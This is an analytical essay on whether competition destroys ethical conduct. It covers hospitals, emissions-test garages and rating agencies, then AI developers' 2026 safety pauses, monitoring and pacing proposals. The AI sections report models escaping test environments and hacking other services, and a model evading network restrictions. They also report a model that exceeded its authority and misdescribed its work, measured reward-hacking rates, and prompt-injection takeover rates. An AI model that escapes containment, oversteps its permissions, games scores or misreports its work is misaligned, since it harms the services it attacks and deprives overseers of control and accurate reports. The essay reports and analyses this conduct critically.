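The economist Andrei Shleifer argued in a short 2004 paper, *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, that competition does much to spread unethical practices. His examples include child labour, bribery and the manipulation of company earnings, all of which people often blame on greed.

Suppose importers owe a duty of $20 on each crate, but a customs officer will settle for $5 and a $5 bribe. An importer who bribes the officer saves $10 a crate and can cut prices by that much. Honest importers then lose business, the same share shift as in the two-firm game. Those who match the lower price keep their customers but earn less. Shleifer argued that people with lower incomes will give up less money to behave ethically. An importer who earns $30 a crate might give up $10 to stay honest, but one who earns $8 a crate can't.

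This mechanism works only if customers don't notice the bad conduct or don't mind it. If they noticed and cared, an honest importer could charge more.

### English hospitals under two kinds of competition

From 1991 to 1997, NHS hospitals in England competed for contracts from local health authorities and some family doctors, who bought care for their patients. Buyers and hospitals negotiated prices. The buyers mainly wanted more operations and shorter waits, and the public had no data on the quality of care at each hospital.

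Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and quality*, used deaths after heart attacks to measure the quality that buyers couldn't see. They compared hospitals with more or fewer rivals within a 30-minute drive, using data from 1991 to 1999 (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003 working paper). They could also compare years, because the government promoted competition until 1995, then played it down, and discouraged it after 1997.

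Death rates were higher where hospitals faced more competition, and the gap was widest around 1995, when competition peaked. The 2003 paper estimates that, over the whole period, this effect more than offset the lives saved by better technology. However, waiting times were shorter where there was more competition. Propper and colleagues concluded that hospitals had cut unmeasured aspects of quality to shorten waiting times, which were measured.

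The main weakness is that heart attacks are emergencies. Ambulances take these patients to the nearest hospital, so a hospital with poor heart care doesn't lose them to a rival. Hospitals may have neglected heart attack patients while improving the planned operations they did have to compete for. Propper and colleagues accept that competition could therefore have raised quality overall.

In 2006 the government brought competition back in a different form. Patients who needed planned treatment could now choose from five hospitals, and the government paid the chosen hospital a fixed price. The reform covered all of England at once, so *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals that had rivals nearby with more isolated ones, before the reform (2003) and after it (2007). It measured competition by predicting where patients would go from distance and other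 characteristics, because using their actual choices would have made a good hospital that attracted everyone look like a monopoly.

Gaynor and colleagues estimated in a 2011 working paper that, after the reform, the death rate from heart attacks was 2.46% lower in a market that was 10% less concentrated. Their heart-attack data covered about 125 hospitals in each year. By that estimate, the reform reduced heart-attack deaths about 10% more where three equal hospitals shared the patients than where two did. With an average death rate of 13.2%, that is about 13 deaths per 1,000 patients. Deaths from all causes also fell, though by less, and spending didn't rise. The same comparison for 2001 and 2003, before the reform, showed no effect.

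We can't tell from these data what managers and doctors did differently. Competition may have improved management. Propper, in *Competition, Incentives and the English NHS*, cites a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that made use of British governments' reluctance to close hospitals in closely fought constituencies. Because of that reluctance, hospitals there have more rivals for reasons unrelated to their quality. Hospitals with more rivals seemed to be better managed, and better management was associated with fewer deaths.

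### What the two periods show about measurement

Carol Propper worked on both hospital studies, and both used heart-attack deaths to measure quality, so the opposite results don't come from rival research groups or different measures. Competition was associated with worse outcomes for patients when quality was invisible and better outcomes once it was visible, but several other things also changed, so visibility alone may not explain the difference.

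| | 1991–97 | From 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Buyers and hospitals negotiated them | The government fixed them |
| Who chose the hospital | Health authorities and some family doctors | Patients, with their doctors' help |
| Public data on quality | None for individual hospitals | Waiting times, and death and infection rates from 2007 |
| Heart-attack deaths where competition was stronger | Higher | Lower |

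Hospitals also had a new reason to perform well in the 2000s, because those that managed their money and waiting times well could gain more independence and keep their surpluses.

Fixed prices alone might explain the reversal. Suppose the government pays £5,000 for an operation that costs £4,500. A hospital that spends another £200 per patient on nursing still earns £300 on each extra patient it attracts, so it competes on quality. If prices are negotiable, a rival can offer the operation for £4,700 and make up the difference by cutting something the buyer can't see. American studies fit this explanation. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, usually pays fixed prices, and most studies of it find that competition improves quality. Where hospitals set their own prices, the results are mixed.

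Comparing outcomes within the 1990s is a better test of measurement. The same hospitals, under the same price rules, improved their waiting times while their heart-attack care got worse, which differences in prices or incentives between the two periods can't explain. But even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of measurement, because waiting times were easier to see than death rates and also mattered for planned operations, which buyers could move elsewhere.

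Heart-attack patients did not choose their hospitals in the later period either. Any benefit to them must have been a by-product of competition for other patients, and Mordoh (2011), in *Critical Review of the Quality and Competition Measures*, found that researchers poorly understood how this would work. The researchers also relied on a proxy, using heart-attack deaths to measure the quality of a whole hospital, which Mordoh questioned. In English data, the correlation between heart-attack deaths and overall hospital deaths was 0.33, so one accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. Bevan and Skellern reviewed the evidence from both periods and questioned whether it supported the government's plans to extend competition further.

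### Garages that pass polluting cars

Hospital patients want good care, but a driver who takes an old car for an emissions test wants it to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust aren't the garage's customers.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't compete on price, but they could compete by being lenient. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year. On average 42% of drivers came back, so a garage lost nearly five customers for every 100 cars it failed. Repairs and servicing for a 2006 Jeep cost about $2,200 a year, roughly half of which was gross profit. If all its customers drove such cars, a garage would lose about $50 in gross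 profit for each car it failed, more than four times the $11 fee.

Bennett and colleagues counted the rivals within 0.2 miles of each garage and adjusted for each car's age, mileage, make and model, and for the area. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so about one in 80 cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect. New garages, 40% of which closed within a year, responded most strongly to rivals. Luxury cars got no extra leniency, apparently because their owners are less likely to shop around.

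Bennett and colleagues used pass rates to infer that mechanics cheated, and they compared places with different numbers of garages rather than following the same places as competition grew. Garages with more neighbours might also have passed more cars because they learned legitimate techniques from each other. But garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of the New York police, had no customers to lose, and they didn't pass more cars when other garages were near.

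Unlike the hospital studies, the study also covers a change in how hard it was to falsify the measure. A car's computer stores fault codes, which a mechanic can erase. Erasing them also resets several "readiness indicators", which stay unset until the car has been driven far enough for the computer to check itself again. Cars from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two unset indicators, but cars from 2001 onwards could have only one. In a laboratory study, the stricter limit halved the number of faulty cars that could pass after their codes were erased.

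Each nearby rival raised the pass rate for the older cars by about 0.25 points but had essentially no effect on the rate for the newer ones. The garages, prices and penalties were the same for both groups, so this is the best evidence in these studies that a better measure can stop rivals from exploiting it. Age may still explain part of the difference, since owners of older cars have more faults to hide.

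### Rating agencies and their reputations

Companies that sell bonds pay rating agencies to judge how likely the companies are to repay. The companies want high ratings, which let them borrow more cheaply, while investors want accurate ones. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business for decades. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of the ratings in a typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

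Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used Fitch's uneven growth across industries to study how the two older agencies' ratings of firms responded to competition from 1995 to 2006. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, Fitch's average share of ratings rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, sea and road transport. When Fitch's share of an industry rose by 14 percentage points, the older agencies' ratings there rose by an average of about a fifth of a step, or a ninth with a stricter adjustment for differences between firms.

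Ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch's share was low, firms that the agencies rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms they rated safe. Where its share was high, the ratio was only 2.2.

Fitch didn't expand at random, so something else about these industries could explain the results. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's profits or borrowing, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanations. The study covers corporate bonds, not the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

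Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is reputation. Suppose an honest low rating would cost an agency a $100,000 fee now, but a reputation for honesty would bring in an extra $120,000 later, so the agency profits from being honest. If a new rival then takes a quarter of the later business, that reputation is worth only $90,000, which is less than the fee. The agency's future profits had worked as a kind of slack that let it give up the fee, and competition removed that slack. Feedback is also slow. Agencies first rate many bonds ten or twenty years before they mature, so a generous rating can go unpunished for a long time.

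### When rivals make conduct better

Share analysts also make financial forecasts, but Becker and Milbourn cite research in which competition improved the analysts' work. Investors pay for this work indirectly, through the institutions that use it, and the forecasts prove right or wrong within months. Even among rating agencies, the effect of competition depends on the market. When Standard & Poor's began to rate insurers, which only one agency had rated until then, ratings became more informative. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a later study of government debt ratings, also appears to contradict the corporate results by showing that competition weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings.

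Broader evidence points the same way. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), the researchers' own summary of their study, reports that competition deters corporate misconduct. Firms did worse in their markets after misbehaving, but the effect was significant only if they faced competitive pressure. Firms under such pressure also tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. This makes sense if customers learn of the misconduct and dislike it, since they can punish a firm only if they can buy elsewhere.

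The studies suggest that competing firms correct a bad measure when paying customers want actual quality and find out soon enough to switch if they aren't getting it, but exploit the measure when customers see only the measure or prefer a flattering one. The mutual insurer's household customers are like the hospital buyers of the 1990s, who saw prices and waiting times but not deaths.

These studies support the five-premise argument less than they may seem to, because none of them includes a firm with no competitors. Going from two rating agencies to three is different from going from one to two, and a New York garage with no rival within 0.2 miles may have several within a mile. The studies show how more competition affects firms that already face some, whereas the argument compares rivals with an operator that faces none. Such an operator may misuse its position in other ways, as the English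 ministers did with their unaudited waiting-time figures.

### If buyers and auditors are AI systems

In an AI-run economy, households might be able to compare insurers as well as a large employer can. An AI adviser that served a million households, each making one large claim every twenty years, would see about 50,000 claims a year. If ten insurers each had a tenth of these customers, the adviser would see 5,000 settlements a year from each, and competition would start to favour fair insurers. The insurers' agents might respond by recognising the adviser's clients and underpaying only other customers.

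The same technology could make things worse where the customer wants a flattering result. Time and distance limited the leniency in New York, since few people will drive around all day to find an easy test. An AI agent could try every auditor in the country. Suppose a firm needs a safety certificate for a faulty product, and each auditor has a 2% chance of missing the fault, independently of the others. The firm has about a 6% chance of getting a certificate if it tries three auditors and about a 98% chance if it tries 200, even though every auditor is honest.

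A rule that makes auditors publish every result would help. Moody's and Standard & Poor's come close to this by rating nearly all public corporate bonds in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. An issuer therefore can't hide either agency's bad rating by hiring a different agency.

AI auditors could also become more lenient without anyone at the auditing firm choosing it. This could happen if the firm trains its system partly on whether clients renew their contracts. Renewals happen every year, while the failures that would expose a generous audit may take ten years to appear, so the training data would often reward pleasing clients and rarely reward strictness. If many auditors used the same underlying model, a second opinion would add little, because they would all miss the same faults and a client could practise on a copy of the model before submitting anything.

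On the other hand, AI systems might let a regulator cheaply test auditors with planted cases, as the insurer's managers could test a new audit. The newer cars in New York suggest that a modest obstacle to cheating can be enough. Such tests would depend on auditors being unable to tell the planted cases from real ones.

People's reluctance to do wrong may also limit misconduct. In Thanassoulis's (2022) model of competition, markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response, or if firms respond to new rivals by specialising. A claims handler told to make a low offer to a widow over the telephone may refuse. When an AI system makes the offer, any reluctance has to come from its training, and an insurer would save money by training it away.

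### Whether wealth pays for better conduct

Shleifer suggested that competition may be good for ethics in the long run because it makes economies grow, and he didn't conclude that societies should restrain it. Richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct, and their idea of what is ethical may also improve. For example, parents who earn enough to keep their children in school usually do so, and they come to think of child labour as wrong.

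A correction that costs 5% of income should be easier to bear if AI makes an economy ten times as rich, but customers, owners or taxpayers would have to pay for it, because hard competition can keep firms' profit margins thin however rich the country is. Customers will pay extra for fair claims handling only if they can tell which insurer provides it, which again depends on measurement. Taxpayers could pay for inspectors and decoy claims without having to judge the insurers on their own.

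The new wealth would also have to reach people who care about the harm. Drivers in New York could mostly afford cleaner cars than drivers in poorer places, yet their garages passed cars that should have failed, because an honest test mainly benefited strangers. Attitudes to child labour took generations to change. In an economy that doubled every year, incomes could rise tenfold in under four years, while the laws and habits that turn wealth into better conduct might take much longer to develop.

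## What AI developers did when correction was costly

In 2026, the leading AI developers repeatedly had to choose between slowing down for safety and keeping pace with each other. Their choices partly test the fifth premise, that rivals can't correct their targets without losing their position. But their race differed from an AI-run economy. People still made the main decisions, only a handful of firms were in the lead, and most of the disputed precautions dealt with hacking and weapons rather than faulty targets.

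### Anthropic stops promising to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditional commitments, in September 2023. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before it went further. The company hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies and that, if a model did gain such an ability, this would give it evidence to persuade governments to act.

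Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare the earlier terms with those of version 3.0, which Anthropic published on 24 February 2026.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause, unless rivals go ahead without equivalent safeguards | No general commitment to pause |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
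| Security against theft by hostile states | A commitment for later models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Models that can automate AI research | A full case that risks are acceptable | Public safety goals, with a strong safety case recommended to the industry |
| Reporting | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | An overall risk report every three to six months |

The old promise was weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second also allowed this if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's default has since changed from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals didn't match them, to weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same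 or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a light revision from April, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is very close to the fifth premise, and it comes from a company that knows its own costs. But Anthropic was also justifying its decision to relax a rule that constrained it. It conceded that the situation had not yet arisen, so its argument is a prediction about how competition would affect a cautious developer.

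When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had managed to introduce its existing safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. It doubted that this would remain true at higher levels, partly for reasons unrelated to competition. The research organisation RAND has defined a security standard for stopping the most capable state hackers, but says that meeting it is currently impossible, even for a company with no competitors, and is likely to require help from national security agencies.

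The company also had trouble telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. This casts doubt on the second premise, that people notice a problem while they can still correct it.

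Williams and Freund describe another fault in the old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to do so. Soviet factory directors hid their spare capacity for a similar reason.

Version 3.1 sets out when Anthropic will still delay. If it has a clear lead in developing an extremely capable model, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will match their precautions, delaying if necessary. It makes no such promise if a careless rival is close behind, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. These terms suit a race in which each firm wants to stop if the others do, but each firm needs good evidence of what the others are doing, which Anthropic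 admits it will often lack.

Critics thought Anthropic had given up too much. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to the rest of the world, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable but justifying the model's release anyway would have much less effect. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and note that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

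Their strongest criticism is that, even given the collective action problem, Anthropic could have made more promises that required little sacrifice, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before each release of a very capable model. Competition can excuse a firm only from corrections that require a large sacrifice. Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

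### OpenAI pauses its training

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, along with four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in a different model, Astra.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and a score reinforces whatever worked. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting for more secure computers. Forlini reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*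 (2026) that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety.

OpenAI also began to monitor much more of what its models did during training and testing. It estimated that this would add about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. If that work took 40% of the company's computing power, monitoring would add 8% to the total. Unlike the two-week pause, monitoring requires extra computing power for as long as it continues.

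OpenAI did not visibly lose its position because of the pause. On 3 September, 16 days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly released. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI said the model surpassed Anthropic's best, though it at first gave only businesses access so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI might have been further ahead without the pause, but any such loss looks like the one-off kind that Christiano expected firms to survive.

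A second and wider pause followed within weeks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September, when a model in training got round a restriction on its network access and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run. The company's August rules had given staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm after the most serious alerts. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most powerful models, and stopped running them with tools, until it had further safeguards.

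On 28 September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authority and on telling users what work it had done. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. Google released four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so customers who wanted a new model in October could get one from a rival.

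At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". It gave no figure for lost sales or time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow the release of models. OpenAI therefore seems to have accepted some loss to its rivals, which a strict reading of the fifth premise rules out.

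### What Anthropic did meanwhile

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's first pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on the Friday before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. It argued that those safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary. But Anthropic's own models had recently gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests, after someone accidentally gave them an internet connection.

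The two companies made different choices in August while competing for the same customers. OpenAI stopped part of its work without an assurance that its main rival would do the same. This doesn't mean that one company was careful and the other careless, because they may have had different models and evidence.

By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the whole industry to slow down. On 30 November he announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks. It moved the start from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the announcement, adds that Anthropic was holding back general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, and that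 no particular incident had prompted the training delay.

Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's nearest rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead. Anthropic chose to delay although it had not promised to, nine months after it declined to commit to a unilateral pause. The February policy change was therefore a weaker guide to its later conduct than it seemed at the time. OpenAI's two pauses may have made the decision easier, but Anthropic still had no guarantee that Google would wait.

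### Which precautions corrected a target

A model that can break into a bank is dangerous even if its objective is perfect, because someone might steal or misuse it. Isolating it from the internet is a security measure and does not correct its objective. By contrast, reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, is a clear case of a proxy going wrong.

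| Decision | Main reason given | Link to faulty targets |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's new policy, February | Rivals may not match costly safeguards | Weak: mostly weapons, theft and sabotage |
| OpenAI's first pause, August | Containing and monitoring models that can hack | Partial: also aimed to reduce reward hacking |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | A model got round its network restrictions | Unclear |
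| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model exceeded its authority and misdescribed its work | Possibly strong |
| Anthropic's delay, November | Security and alignment | Partial |

Some of the August changes were corrections in the sense of the five-premise argument. OpenAI said it was improving its reward models, which score a model's behaviour in training, so that they would detect and discourage unsafe actions. It said it was also training models not to exploit weaknesses in the scoring. But it announced these changes together with the security work, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay they caused.

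GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest case to the insurer's agents. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain on a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. The new model gave up less often than earlier ones, but it sometimes continued without asking permission.

A score based on finished tasks could produce this behaviour. Suppose an agent needs a file that it isn't allowed to open. If it stops to ask, it gets no credit until somebody answers, but it can finish the task and score well by finding another way in. But OpenAI hasn't published how it trained GPT-6.1 Astra, so the fault may have come from something else, such as the model learning a sound objective badly.

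Whatever the cause, OpenAI gave up something customers would probably have liked, since a persistent agent finishes more work and many users would never notice that it had gone beyond its instructions. This makes the decision better evidence against the fifth premise than the security pauses are, although the sacrifice was short because GPT-6.2 Astra followed so soon.

### Other reasons to slow down

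OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* had already limited the company's options to some extent. It required enough safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reached the critical threshold. Ignoring the policy would have been embarrassing, especially a few weeks after OpenAI's models had hacked another company.

Developers also faced political pressure, but it was mixed. In August, American lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). But Trump had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and called the fear that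 AI could endanger humanity a hoax.

Staff can also punish a careless developer by leaving. Axios quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, as arguing that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. The company had recently lost several senior people who worked on safety or ethics. Amodei has tried to use similar pressure on competitors. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice.

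In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but warns that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false impression of what matters to recruits. He also objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence while encouraging them to adopt better practices.

Pressures like these can make correction profitable. Suppose releasing a flawed model two months early would earn a company an extra $500 million but carry a 10% chance of an incident that would cost it $6 billion through lost customers and staff and through lawsuits. The expected loss of $600 million exceeds the gain, so a company that cared only about money would wait. In the two-firm game, this is like a share shift towards the firm that corrects.

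OpenAI may have acted from conviction, from this kind of calculation, or from both. Either way, its conduct shows that strong rivals don't always prevent an expensive correction. But a developer might not pay as much to correct a harm that, unlike the hacks or ChatGPT's flattery in 2025, got no press coverage.

### How much rivals differ

Developers in the same market sell models that behave very differently. In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security startup, published its measurements of how often AI agents engaged in reward hacking across 25 scenarios that gave them an opportunity to cheat. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports most of the rates below. The last column applies each rate to an agent that meets 50 such opportunities a day.

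| Model | Developer | Cheating rate | Cheats per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 25 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | 31 |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and the rates for Google's two models differ by a factor of almost eight. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice that developers aim for very close to 0%, because agents encounter such opportunities many times a day in ordinary work. Even the lowest rate here is above that target.

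These figures show that competition doesn't force every developer to tolerate the same amount of cheating. The table doesn't measure how much developers gave up to reach the lower rates, which may have been a lot or almost nothing. It also doesn't explain why the other rates are higher. The developers may have different skills, priorities or training methods, and the models differ in size and age.

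The ranking also changes with the kind of fault. Gray Swan measured how often attackers could take over an agent by hiding instructions in the material it was reading. Two Google models did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an Nvidia model.

Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes that publishing the results will start a "race to the top". This could work as public data on English hospitals did in the 2000s, by letting buyers see a fault before they choose. But the rate is itself a proxy, and a developer might lower it by training its models on similar scenarios without making them more honest elsewhere.

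### Attempts to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter by itself gave companies no more room to correct their targets, because they faced the same rivals the next morning.

Its value depends on whether the tools could quickly verify that a rival had stopped a training run. That would give developers the fast detection that ends the race in Fudenberg and Koh's model. They did not have it in November, when OpenAI complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards.

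Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that each developer let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's, to check whether it followed its stated safety practices. The evaluators could also report incidents and examine how the company trained its models. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for the essay, and that OpenAI agreed to admit evaluators.

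Evaluators at rival firms would remove some of a firm's fear of being the only one to correct a target, but they would not make the rivals join in. Amodei also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his warning that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Without that support, an agreement to release products more slowly could look like a cartel.

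On 30 November, Amodei set out what a law might contain. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists risk assessments before companies train or internally use advanced models, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they go further. The fifth proposal, which bears most directly on slack, would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.

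Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days before using a new model internally, except for safety research. The delay is a real disadvantage because Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker. During the wait, other researchers have to use an older model, while a competitor with no such rule can use its best model from the first day.

A legally required wait before using new models for research would remove part of that disadvantage. Suppose a developer needs 60 days to correct the scoring and retrain after finding that its new model cheats on tests. Today, a rival could spend those 60 days using its own new model for research. If both had to wait 75 days from the same date, the developer could finish the correction during the wait and not fall behind. A correction that took 120 days would put it 45 days behind instead of 120.

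The law would have to define "new model" carefully. If a retrained model counted as new, its wait would start again and the developer would fall behind rivals for making the correction. The proposed wait also applies only to building successors, so a rival could keep selling its product while the careful developer fixed its own. The wait would therefore have done little to protect OpenAI's sales when the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

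Developers not covered by the law would gain ground while the others waited. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day wait delayed American progress by the full 90 days, the waits for two generations of models would shorten that lead by about six months. The lead would actually shrink by less, because people and older models would keep working. Amodei wants tighter chip export controls and better protection against model theft, partly to preserve the lead. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks the plan is too weak and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

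OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold, so that caution would no longer put a company at a competitive disadvantage. It suggested measuring capability largely by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and published its own progress on that measure. A shared threshold would give a slower firm time if its rivals also had to stop there. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know how close their rivals are may take less care, so publishing the figures before anyone has to stop could be risky.

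### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep competitors out. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, similarly argued that large developers would write the rules and then shut out competitors, because only large developers can afford the lawyers such rules require. In China, the state-owned *Global Times* accused Amodei of wanting to preserve American dominance through "regulatory monopolies".

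The plan could have that effect even if Amodei is sincere. If the assessments, evaluators and lawyers cost each frontier developer $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 25% for a newcomer that takes in $200 million. Some newcomers would give up, and the remaining companies would have fewer rivals.

Large developers would then have more slack to correct a target, while newcomers would have less because they would have to pay for compliance first. In most of the race models, having fewer competitors does reduce the danger. But large developers might spend their slack on something else, as protected American managers did in the 1980s. Any benefit from capture therefore depends on the fourth premise, that an actor with little competition would choose to pay for correction.

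Le Pogam also objected that the plan covers AI alignment at length but doesn't address how to align the officials who could block it. A regulator would probably judge developers by things it could measure, such as completed assessments or scores on approved tests. Developers would then have a reason to do better on those measures, and only the regulator could correct the target for the whole industry.
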